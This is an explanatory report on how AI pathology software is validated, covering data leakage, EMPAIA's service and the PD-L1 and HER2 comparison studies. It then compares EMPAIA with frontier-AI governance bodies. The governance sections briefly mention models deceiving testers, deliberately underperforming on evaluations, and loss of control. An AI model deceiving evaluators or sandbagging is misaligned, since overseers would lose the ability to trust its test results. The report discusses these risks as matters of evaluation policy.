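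Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured the effect by dividing the same data in both ways. When the tiles were divided randomly, the programs distinguished eight types of breast tumour in images from 82 patients with 94% accuracy. When the researchers kept all of each patient's tiles on one side of the division, accuracy fell to 64% with one classification method and 60% with another. On an easier task, telling different organs apart, the division made almost no difference. The size of the error therefore depends on the task, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct for it.

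Slides from the same hospital also resemble each other, so separating patients is not enough. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection from many hospitals, and trained a program to identify which hospital had sent a slide. Its average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer, and remained above 0.85 after they evened out the colours.

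A program may use this hospital signature as a shortcut. If most of one hospital's slides come from patients with advanced disease, the program can predict advanced disease by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues trained programs to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, first with slides from the same hospitals in training and testing, and then with slides from different hospitals. When the hospitals differed, the AUC was lower by 0.069 on average, and the programs could no longer detect 20 of the 56 features they had seemed able to predict. Homeyer and colleagues cite this study when they recommend that development and test images come from different clinical sites as well as different patients.

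Newer programs have the same problem. Many build on foundation models, which developers train on large numbers of slides and then adapt to particular tasks. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models. The models' output indicated which medical centre a slide came from more accurately than it indicated the type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 models and found none fully robust to differences between centres.

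Researchers still break both rules, four years after the committee published them. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined public data for models that answer questions about slides. Every patient in the widely used WSI-VQA test set also appeared in the training data of another project, WSI-Bench. In WSI-Bench's own test set, 83% of the patients were also in its training data. WSI-VQA kept patients in its own training and test data apart, but every hospital in its test data was also in its training data. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the field's dependence on TCGA. Developers can remove overlapping patients by checking identification numbers, but to avoid overlapping hospitals they need slides from elsewhere.

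### Using the test once and reporting it in full

According to Homeyer and colleagues, testers should use a test set only once, on a finished program. If developers adjust a program after seeing its score, they begin to fit it to those particular slides, and the next score will be a less reliable measure of how it performs on new patients' slides. For the same reason, Homeyer and colleagues advise against public datasets, which developers may have used without realising it, and would prefer an independent body to run the test on unpublished slides.

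Finally, the committee recommends that testers report how they built the test set. They should name the laboratories, equipment and software versions, explain how they labelled the slides, and say what they excluded and why. Readers can then judge whether the test suits their own laboratory, and other testers can collect more data in the same way. The committee urges testers to record as much as they can at the start, because missing details are difficult or impossible to recover later.

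The lung cancer review found that about 90% of the studies did not report what proportion of the samples belonged to each cancer type and stage. Some used more than 1,000 samples without saying how many patients these came from.

A tester can report fully on a dataset without releasing the images. Homeyer and colleagues also suggest hashing, which turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A tester can use such codes to show that two programs were tested on the same images while keeping the images private.

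### The validation service

EMPAIA began to apply this advice with its App Validation Service. A vendor submits a program, EMPAIA runs it on data the vendor has never seen, and the vendor receives a report on the program's strengths and weaknesses.

The service started with one task in non-small cell lung cancer, the measurement of a protein called PD-L1. Doctors use this measurement to decide which patients should receive certain immunotherapies. Laboratory staff apply an antibody that makes the protein visible under the microscope, and a pathologist or program then estimates the tumour proportion score:

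Tumour proportion score = tumour cells with PD-L1 ÷ all tumour cells

Pathologists often disagree about this score. *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* (Hondelink, Hüyük et al., 2021) notes that there is no robust gold standard and that disagreement reaches 20% around the cut-off points, where it could change a patient's treatment. EMPAIA therefore obtained its reference scores from panels at three institutes.

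The antibody also matters, because a program that works with one may not work with another. *Deep Learning for Lung Cancer Diagnosis, Prognosis and Prediction* lists four FDA-approved PD-L1 tests, each with its own antibody and linked to particular drugs. In three of them the pathologist considers only tumour cells, while in the fourth the pathologist also considers immune cells.

EMPAIA's dataset has more than 200 slides from 22 cases and covers eight antibodies. The team scanned every slide on five scanners, which produced more than 1,000 images. This design is good for finding technical faults because if a program scores the same slide at 40% on one scanner and 60% on another, the difference cannot come from the patient or the stain. The vendor's report breaks down the results by tissue region, stain and scanner type, so the company can see what to fix.

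The dataset is much less informative about new patients because its 1,000 images come from only 22 cases, and images of the same tumour tend to produce similar errors. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that in medical surveys, if all the people in a group are identical, measuring more than one of them adds no information, so the effective sample size is the number of groups.

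Suppose a program puts 90% of cases on the correct side of a treatment cut-off. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the margin:

d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin would be about 2 points with 1,000 independent patients, but it is 12 to 13 points with 22. The second figure is rough because the formula works poorly for such small samples. If the program were right in 20 of 22 cases, the Wilson interval, a more suitable method, would put the true rate between about 72% and 97%.

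The images of each tumour differ, so the effective sample size may be somewhat more than 22. Statisticians estimate it as N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of images, m is the number per patient and ρ measures how similar the results for one patient are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 images, about 45 per patient and a ρ of 0.5, the effective size is about 43 and the margin is 9 points, which more scans of the same slides would barely reduce.

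The dataset therefore has far fewer than the 139 positive cases needed for a margin of 5 points, and a subset with 5% of the patients would contain only one person. Zerbe and colleagues call this phase of the service prototypical. A vendor can learn from it that a program fails with a certain scanner, but not how often the program will be right in a hospital.

Vendors do not receive the images, because EMPAIA wants to reuse them for unbiased tests of later programs. Vendors adapt their programs to the EMPAIA platform's common interface, so the service can run them itself without sharing the images. Friends of Cancer Research's *Considerations for Developing Reference Data Sets for Digital Pathology Biomarkers*, an American proposal for shared test data, also recommends that developers finalise their models before the test and that organisers consider hiding the data from developers.

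### How representative is representative enough?

Homeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they left some questions open, most importantly how to decide when a test set represents the target population well enough. The methods for checking size and bias require a precise description of that population, but vendors can usually describe it only roughly, even for software with a single task. A tester can compare patients' ages with hospital records, but nobody has a complete record of how tissue, stains and scans vary across all the laboratories that might buy a program.

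When the committee wrote its paper, the EU's rules for diagnostic products contained no specific requirements for test datasets. A proposed EU law on AI called for data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The FDA expected tests to cover several operators, scanners and clinical sites, as well as difficult cases and relevant subsets, but it asked only for an "appropriate" number of images. Neither the EU nor the FDA explained how a vendor could prove it had met these requirements.

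In practice, vendors had to give a plausible reason why their data were good enough, and the paper suggests using earlier studies as a guide. Those studies typically used thousands of slides from hundreds of patients, but fewer than five sites and fewer than five types of scanner. Many FDA-approved AI devices had also been tested at only a few sites. A vendor that follows these examples may satisfy a regulator without knowing how its program will perform elsewhere.

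The committee thought tests could be less demanding for software that assists a pathologist than for fully automatic software, because the pathologist still makes the diagnosis and can correct mistakes.

Even a representative test set can become outdated as laboratories buy new scanners, change their methods and see a different mix of patients, while the product's intended use stays the same. Vendors must therefore monitor their programs after release, but the EMPAIA committee says the field still needs clear procedures for detecting such changes and updating the performance figures.

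The paper does not cover how to choose a performance measure, run a study with pathologists, obtain patients' consent or reward hospitals for supplying data. To address the central problem, it proposes experiments that would vary the number of laboratories and scanners in a test and measure how much the result improves. Three years later, Arun and colleagues were still calling for experts to agree on how many samples and centres a test needs.

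## What common tests have shown in pathology

The case for common tests depends on three claims: that rivals can agree to run them, that the tests reveal differences between products, and that products or patient care then improve. Each claim needs its own evidence, and most of that evidence comes from outside EMPAIA.

### Drug companies compare their PD-L1 tests

In early 2015 several drug companies were developing immunotherapies for lung cancer, each with its own laboratory test for PD-L1, the protein later chosen for the first task of EMPAIA's validation service. Each test had its own scoring rules and cut-off for treatment. Nobody had compared the tests, and the FDA worried that doctors might use one company's test to choose another company's drug.

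*A Blueprint for the Future* (2016), an article in The Pathologist by two managers at Agilent, one of the companies involved, describes how the rivals responded. That February, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck, AstraZeneca, Roche and the test makers Dako and Ventana met with the FDA and the American Association for Cancer Research. After a public workshop, the six companies proposed a joint comparison called the Blueprint project. The companies supplied resources and technical knowledge, the FDA took part as an observer, and the International Association for the Study of Lung Cancer, a professional society, acted as a neutral party. The comparison was not to delay any company's main trials or patients' access to the drugs. It covered only the most common type of lung cancer and only tests that companies would submit for FDA approval, which excluded tests that laboratories develop for their own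 use.

In the first phase, teams from Ventana and Agilent selected 39 tumours and stained each with four tests. Two pathologists from Ventana and one from Agilent then independently read all 156 slides. Three of the tests (22C3, 28-8 and SP263) stained a similar share of tumour cells, while the fourth, SP142, stained fewer, according to *PD-L1 Immunohistochemistry Assays for Lung Cancer* (2017).

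The tests disagreed more when treatment cut-offs were applied. Of 38 cases, 19 were above the cut-off on every test and five were below it on every test. The other 14, or 37%, would have been classified differently depending on the test and scoring system. That percentage does not apply to patients in general, because the teams had picked tumours to cover the full range of staining. The study also had no data on how patients responded to treatment, so it could not show which classification was right.

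Fred Hirsch, the paper's first author, called the companies' agreement to the comparison "a diplomatic victory" in a market worth more than $1 billion. But in the interview *Programmed Death Ligand 1 Testing*, Hirsch (2017) still advised doctors to use each drug's own test. Nobody knew, for example, whether patients selected with the 28-8 test would do well on the drug linked to 22C3.

The products also kept changing. No PD-L1 test or drug had approval in March 2015, but Agilent received three approvals for two tests during the first phase. The companies prioritized their regulatory work, and the Agilent managers say the changes made it harder to agree on what to compare.

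A second phase used 81 specimens from ordinary practice, added a fifth test and brought in an international panel of pathologists. According to ILCN, the lung cancer society's news publication, the companies had a steering committee, while members of the society's pathology committee carried out the study. The results, published in 2018, confirmed that 22C3, 28-8 and SP263 stained tumour cells very similarly. The pathologists also scored tumour cells consistently, with an intraclass correlation of 0.86 to 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement. For immune cells, which some of the scoring systems also count, the correlation was only 0.18 to 0.19.

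Other researchers have found much the same. *Comparability of PD-L1 immunohistochemistry assays for non-small-cell lung cancer* is a systematic review of 22 studies of agreement between PD-L1 tests. Overall, the studies showed moderate to strong agreement among the same three tests and lower agreement with SP142.

### Ten AI programs score the same breast tumours

Blueprint compared stains that people read, while a more recent common test compared AI programs that measure HER2, a protein that drives the growth of some breast tumours. Pathologists score the staining for HER2 as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. For years, only patients with scores at the upper end could receive drugs that target the protein. In 2022 the FDA approved one such drug, Enhertu, for tumours with low HER2, and in 2025 it approved the drug for "ultralow" tumours, which score 0 but show some staining. Precision Medicine Online's *AI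 Tools Stumped By HER2-Low Breast Cancer Just Like Pathologists, Study Finds* explains that the faintest stains now affect treatment.

Friends of Cancer Research, an American non-profit, brought together software developers, drug companies, pathologists, patient advocates and government scientists to compare programs that score HER2. The group agreed on an analysis plan, and the developers ran their own programs on a shared set of images, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Digital PATH Project*. The findings appeared in *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models* (McKelvey and colleagues, 2026).

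The test used 1,124 whole-slide images from 733 patients, all diagnosed in 2021 at one hospital in Antwerp. Three breast pathologists also scored the images. *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models*, published in ASCO AI in Oncology, reports that the developers could not modify their programs for the test and that only one of the ten programs had regulatory clearance. Seven programs used only slides stained for HER2, two used only slides with the standard stain, and one used both. Five needed some human help, such as marking the tumour.

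McKelvey and colleagues calculated how often each pair of programs gave a slide the same result. The table shows the median pair.

| Choice of scores | Agreement between two programs |
|---|---|
| 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+ | 65.1% |
| 3+ or anything lower | 97.3% |
| 0 or anything higher | 85.6% |
| 0 and 1+ or 2+ and 3+ | 79.9% |

On the full scale, the pathologists agreed with one another somewhat more often, at 70.4%, and programs agreed with pathologists 64.4% of the time.

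Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The median was 0.51 for the full scale and 0.86 for separating 3+ from the rest. An observed agreement of 97.3% and a kappa of 0.86 imply a chance agreement of about 80%, which is high because most of the tumours were not 3+ and two programs would usually agree on that even if they were guessing. When one program scored a slide 3+, another gave the same score 88% of the time, compared with 60% for 1+.

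The programs also differed on which tumours had no HER2. When one program scored a slide 0, a second gave it the same score only about 65% of the time. For a patient whose tumour is near the cutoff between 0 and a higher score, the hospital's choice of software could affect which drugs the doctor considers.

The programs mostly agreed on how many cancer cells a slide contained, so they probably differed in how they judged faint staining. Friends of Cancer Research's *Evaluating AI Agreement in HER2 Assessment Using Whole-Slide Imaging* reports that a pathologist reviewed about 50 slides again and found borderline staining or uneven HER2 in the disputed cases. Jeff Allen, who heads the organisation, said in Diagnostics World News' *Comparison of AI Digital Pathology Tools Finds Means to Measure Performance* that the programs also differed because developers had trained them before low scores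 affected treatment.

This test could measure agreement but not accuracy, because there is no generally accepted reference standard for low HER2. If nine programs score a tumour 0 and one scores it 1+, the one may be right. The slides also came from a single hospital, so the test can show that the programs disagree but not how often they would disagree elsewhere. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using slides from several laboratories in different countries.

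The organisers did not aim to name a winner, and they concealed which program produced which results. This probably made it easier for companies to take part, but a hospital cannot use the study to choose a product. BostonGene still advertised its role in an announcement carried by 1stOncology, *Independent Multi-Vendor Study Validates BostonGene's AI for Precision HER2 Scoring*. However, a study with unnamed products and no reference standard cannot publicly validate a particular product. The study was also not fully independent, because the author list in Friends of Cancer Research's *New Digital PATH Project Manuscript* includes staff from BostonGene, PathAI, Lunit and other companies whose programs took part.

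### Why nobody can rank the PD-L1 programs

A smaller study did name the products it tested. In *Comparative performance of PD-L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms*, Plass, Olteanu and colleagues (2025) compared six pathologists with two commercial programs, Roche's uPath and an application from Visiopharm. All scored the same 51 lung cancer cases, stained with SP263. The reference standard was the median of the pathologists' scores.

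The pathologists in Plass and colleagues' study agreed closely on which tumours had PD-L1 on at least 50% of their cells, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers) of 0.873. At the 1% cut-off, it fell to 0.558. As with HER2, people found it hardest to agree on small amounts of the protein.

At the 50% cut-off, where the pathologists had done best, the programs agreed with them less. Visiopharm's application reached a kappa of 0.672 against the median score, and uPath reached 0.354. With only 51 cases, though, a program that agreed with the pathologists 90% of the time would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. The study is a good reason to check uPath on local slides before relying on it, but it does not establish that Visiopharm's product is better in general.

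Another program did much better on different slides. According to OncoDaily's *AI Validates PD-L1 Scoring in NSCLC*, researchers digitised 80 slides from the Blueprint studies and compared a program called AIM-PD-L1 with 24 pathologists. Depending on the stain, overall agreement ranged from 94.3% to 100% at the 50% cut-off and from 68.6% to 96.2% at the 1% cut-off. These results don't show that AIM-PD-L1 is better than the two programs in the other study, because the cases, stains, pathologists and measures of agreement all differed.

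In *AI for tumour proportion scoring of programmed death-ligand 1 immunohistochemistry*, Webers, Martens and colleagues (2026), a team led from Hasselt University in Belgium, reviewed the public evidence on seven commercial PD-L1 programs and 13 that were non-commercial or still in research. Material on the commercial programs more often covered their intended use, certification and place in the laboratory's workflow, while studies of the others more often explained how the software worked and whether the code or data were available. Few sources reported results at the cut-offs that decide treatment, and few programs had undergone a study that followed new cases at several centres.

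Webers and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not support a universal ranking of programs. A common test would remove some of the obstacles, since every program would be tested on the same slides and against the same reference standard. But they also found that a program's performance depends on the mix of patients, the stain, the scanner and the cut-off, so the best program in one laboratory may not be the best in another. They therefore advise each hospital to shortlist programs that suit the intended use, choose the cut-offs and measures in advance, and compare the programs on its own cases.

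### What vendors publish

If vendors had adopted the EMPAIA committee's recommendations, they would probably publish tests on slides from many laboratories and scanners. The most useful survey of marketed products, *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024), examined 26 products from 15 companies that were approved for sale in the European Economic Area or Great Britain by September 2023. All the products analysed slides with the standard stain, so the survey did not cover programs that read PD-L1 or HER2 stains.

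Only 11 of the 26 products (42%) had a peer-reviewed external validation, meaning a test on slides from an institution that had not supplied the training data. Including preprints raised the number to 14. The slides usually came from one to three sites, although four products had tests with slides from more than 20 sites. About two-thirds of the studies that reported scanner details used only one type of scanner.

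Vendors also funded or supplied an author for 19 of the 23 papers that Matthews and colleagues found on these products. Seven of the 15 products with any publication were approved before their first paper appeared.

The other products were not necessarily poorly tested. European and British rules did not require companies to publish the evidence behind an approval, and 24 of the 26 products had come to market under older rules that let manufacturers certify their own software. Unpublished tests could be better or worse than published ones. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology*, a review of validated programs, warns that many commercial evaluations remain unpublished and that the literature may therefore favour programs that performed well.

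Research on lung cancer programs, many of which are not for sale, has similar gaps. The review by Arun and colleagues, which found external validation in only about a tenth of papers, also examined the quality of 22 studies that included it. All had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, and 86% had a high risk in how researchers chose patients or designed the study. Only four reported sensitivity or specificity. Seven used slides from a single centre, and six used slides from two to four centres.

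The typical test is therefore narrower than the EMPAIA committee wanted, but neither review checked whether vendors had cited or followed the committee's paper. Matthews and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2023, a little over a year after the recommendations appeared, and many of the studies they found must have begun before the recommendations. A fair assessment of the recommendations' effect would compare studies designed before and after 2022. Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field still had to establish best practices for compiling test datasets, which suggests that the committee had not settled the matter.

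### A standard still in draft

An international standard could have more influence than a committee's advice, because hospitals can ask for it in contracts and regulators can refer to it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing one, ISO 24051-2, on digital pathology and AI-based image analysis. ISO's *Medical laboratories* (2025) listed it as a committee draft in October 2025. The updated record, ISO's *Medical laboratories* (2026), shows that a 12-week ballot on the next draft opened on 23 October 2026, so voting should end in mid-January 2027. Nobody can comply with the standard until ISO publishes a final version.

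The draft contains requirements and recommendations for scanning slides, processing the images and analysing them with AI. It is mainly for medical laboratories, but *Medical laboratories* (2026), the project page from the German standards body DIN, says it is also meant for manufacturers and regulators. The stated scope includes no common test set or shared tester. Two vendors could conceivably meet the same requirements with different slides, which would leave their results as hard to compare as they are now.

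Professional societies have concentrated on helping laboratories go digital. In *Digital transformation of pathology*, Eloy, Fraggetta and colleagues (2025) give the European Society of Pathology's advice on equipment, training, data storage and quality control. A Swiss group had already used a more formal process, described in *Swiss Digital Pathology Recommendations* (Janowczyk, Zlobec and colleagues, 2023). Specialists drafted 83 statements, including some on AI, and revised 14 after a first vote. Each then needed more than 66% of voters to agree. Hospitals can use such advice to install and check their systems, but not to find out which of two programs is more accurate.

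### Whether products or patients benefit

Blueprint and the HER2 study leave little doubt that competitors can take a common test and that it can reveal differences they would otherwise miss. The HER2 programs needed only days or weeks to score the slides, according to Diagnostics World News. There is much less evidence that anyone benefits afterwards.

Blueprint influenced laboratory practice. NordiQC, which checks the quality of laboratories' staining, cited Blueprint's second phase when it treated 28-8 and SP263 as equivalent to 22C3 in *Assessment Run C4 2018*. It could then use any of the three to describe the samples it sent to laboratories. This made one part of quality control more flexible, but it is not evidence that more patients received the right drug. Researchers also reused Blueprint's slides to test AIM-PD-L1.

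The HER2 study has so far led to hopes and policy proposals. Mark Stewart of Friends of Cancer Research told Precision Medicine Online that he expected the programs to improve as doctors gained experience with low HER2. The organisation hopes the FDA will clarify how shared reference datasets could support the agency's reviews, and has begun discussing the subject with members of Congress. The organisers could find out whether the test itself improved the programs by giving developers their individual results and testing new versions on fresh slides. They would also need a comparison group of developers who had not received their results, since programs may improve over time anyway.

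Benefits to patients would be even harder to demonstrate, because researchers would have to compare treatment decisions, and eventually patients' health, between hospitals that used a common test to help choose software and hospitals that did not. The study in which 16 pathologists found more cancers with Paige Prostate shows that a program can improve how people read slides. But it evaluated only one product, so it does not show whether comparing products helps.

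EMPAIA can take little credit for this record. Blueprint began four years before EMPAIA won its funding, and Friends of Cancer Research does not list EMPAIA among its many partners in the HER2 study. Some of the researchers who compared uPath with Visiopharm's program work at the Medical University of Graz, which ran EMPAIA's Austrian sister project, but that link is not enough to credit EMPAIA with the study.

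EMPAIA's validation service keeps the slides and runs the vendors' software itself, whereas in the HER2 study the developers ran their own programs on images the organisers shared with them. EMPAIA's method is better suited to repeated testing, but it has covered only 22 lung cancer cases and has not yet produced a comparison on the scale of the HER2 study.

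## The case for a forum that includes the developers

EMPAIA let the companies that sell pathology software help decide how it should be tested. Under the same approach, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals would help write the tests their own frontier models must take. Some supporters have in mind a forum of developers alone, while others want to include researchers, users and civil society. Critics would rather leave the tests to government institutes or private evaluators.

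### What the developers know

The case for including developers begins with their expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that four developers founded in 2023, says in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* that it works by "drawing on the technical and operational expertise of its member firms". Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model. The Forum's report on capability assessments therefore advises them to work closely with the engineers who carried out the last stages of training, because these engineers know which prompts, tools and extra training get the most out of the model.

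Developers also have the models before anyone else, and some dangers can arise before release. A model might deceive its testers or take actions nobody planned, and thieves might steal it during training. Some developers therefore track simple scores as they train a model and start fuller tests when the scores jump. An outsider who receives the finished model two weeks before release cannot do this.

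Finally, developers know which tests they can run in practice. According to the Forum, automated comparisons with an older model take days, and a test for one critical ability takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. A simulated attack takes so many resources that it may not be feasible for every model, but a committee without developers might require one before every release. EMPAIA avoided this kind of mistake by asking vendors what their products needed before it designed the interface.

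US President Donald Trump made the argument more bluntly in September 2026. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

But developers can give outsiders access to a model. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards three weeks before the release and found a flaw that OpenAI then fixed. Developers can also explain costs and timing to a committee without sitting on it. Elicitation is harder to hand over because it is a skill that changes with each new model, and this is the strongest reason to include developers in the forum.

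Developers' expertise also has limits. The Forum says that identifying which abilities would remove an obstacle to a biological attack requires subject specialists, often from outside the company. And an engineer who can draw out all of a model's information about viruses has no special authority to decide how much of the resulting risk the public should bear. The EMPAIA committee did not face that question because it set no pass mark.

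### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The annual report lists six board members, one from each of these companies. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. An organisation that only uses or only studies frontier models therefore cannot join. EMPAIA's network, by contrast, included professional associations, laboratories and the pathologists who would use the software.

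Outsiders still have some influence. The Forum's biology group holds regular meetings with biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies. Three other groups cover cyberattacks, protecting models from theft and tampering, and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them.

The Frontier Model Forum mainly produces documents. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026. Five of the briefs have "preliminary" in their titles and two have "emerging". The titles refer to taxonomies, thresholds and best practices, but none refers to a common test set or evaluation protocol.

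The 2025 report on capability assessments, which comes closest to the EMPAIA committee's paper, describes practice without setting a protocol. It sensibly advises testers to prompt the models they compare in the same way, check that test questions have not leaked into the training data, repeat each test with varied wording, and find out whether a low score reflects refusal or deliberate underperformance. But it does not specify which benchmarks a company must run, how many attempts the model gets or what score should cause concern. It repeatedly tells developers that they may adapt the approaches to their own situation, and adds that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid".

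The Forum acknowledges that developers may run and score the same benchmark inconsistently unless someone carefully standardises it. The EMPAIA committee gave vendors less freedom than the Forum gives developers. It told them, for example, to define the target population before collecting data and to use a test set only once. The Forum's nearest equivalent is writing down the method and scoring rules before a test, which it says some developers may choose to do. It warns that this may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover an experiment's flaws only while running it.

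The members have come closest to agreement on biology. According to the annual report, a brief from May 2025 describes an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. But agreeing on a threshold is easier than agreeing on how to measure whether a model has reached it. Two laboratories may apply the same 50% PD-L1 cutoff for treatment and still classify the same patient differently because they use different stains, a problem seen in the drug companies' Blueprint comparison.

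Another brief addresses a problem that pathology vendors did not have, which is that a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous virus could itself be dangerous. The Forum proposes three tiers of disclosure, with some results for the public, some for trusted experts and some for the company alone. A common biology test might therefore produce results that most people could never see.

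The Forum has also helped pay for shared tests. The $12 million AI Safety Fund gets its money from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant went towards SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, and another paid for about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. Outsiders wrote the questions for both.

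There is still no common way to run the virology test. To fix this, the companies would need to agree on which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how to treat refusals. These are uncontroversial, practical details that the Forum's members know best.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information on three subjects: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that discovers a new way to defeat safeguards can warn rivals whose models may have the same weakness. This is pre-competitive cooperation much like EMPAIA's, since companies don't use rivals' unrepaired flaws to advertise their own products. But members can share findings without using the same tests. If one member tells the others that its model has crossed a risk threshold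 in biology, nothing in the Forum's description of the agreement requires them to run the same test on their own models.

The Forum is about as large as EMPAIA was. Its operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, while EMPAIA's consortium received about €3.8 million a year. The Forum calls itself "industry-supported", whereas public money paid for EMPAIA's interface and test recommendations. EMPAIA could tell suspicious vendors that it had nothing to sell. The Forum has to convince people other than the developers, because the companies that support it also make the models that need testing.

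### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement at the White House. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", although Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

A competitor wrote the first draft of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came out of a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had during a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a text, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. Stan cites reports that Huang and government officials also helped shape the wording. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the pledge, but did not sign it.

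The agreement asks each company for four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text at length:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
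- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The third layer falls short of shared testing because it only requires an auditor to check a company's controls against that company's own intentions. In a pathology laboratory, an inspector might confirm that staff calibrate the scanner every week, as the laboratory's manual requires. That check is useful, but it does not measure how many cancers the software misses. Two frontier developers could both pass their audits while using different tests and thresholds.

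Under the four layers, each company monitors itself and chooses its own auditor, and none has to let a rival examine its models or repeat its tests. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported Trump's statement that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", but the four layers do not provide for that.

The agreement set no deadlines or penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December, the signatories met the government's AI task force and agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (which lists SpaceX where the September reports listed xAI).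 They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with some questions left open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg responded to those who wanted more by calling the agreement "a start".

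*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that auditors need rules too, because otherwise a careful firm may lose business to one that does less work. The auditor who wrote it has a commercial interest in such rules, but the concern is reasonable, since a company that can choose any auditor and define its own controls has little reason to choose a demanding one.

That autumn, developers signed another set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles, and the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles call for a "human-centred approach"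 to AI. An outside body wrote them, but they are far too general to serve as a test.

These groups overlap only in part. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have seats on the Forum's board and signed the Joint Commitment. Amazon and Microsoft have seats but did not sign, while xAI and Nvidia signed but have no seats. A protocol that the Forum's members agreed on would not automatically cover xAI, and one that grew out of the Joint Commitment would not cover Amazon or Microsoft.

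### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union tried a much larger forum. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, but leaves much of the detail open. To fill in that detail, the European Commission invited developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups to help prepare a Code of Practice. Work began in September 2024, and more than 1,000 participants had contributed by the time the Commission published the final text in July 2025.

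The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to lead four working groups and write the code. They produced three drafts and a final version. Participants commented on each draft in meetings and in writing, and when comments conflicted, the experts decided without a vote. The developers were consulted, whereas the vendors' staff on EMPAIA's committee were co-authors.

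One dispute concerned which dangers every developer of a very powerful model must assess. The early drafts included large-scale discrimination among them. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for developers to consider, and civil society groups objected. The final code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

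Critics also complained about access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that developers had received their own workshops with the experts, while other participants had fewer chances to be heard. The Commission had a practical reason to consult developers separately, because they would have to carry out the measures. But even a forum with a thousand members can give a few of them much more influence than the rest.

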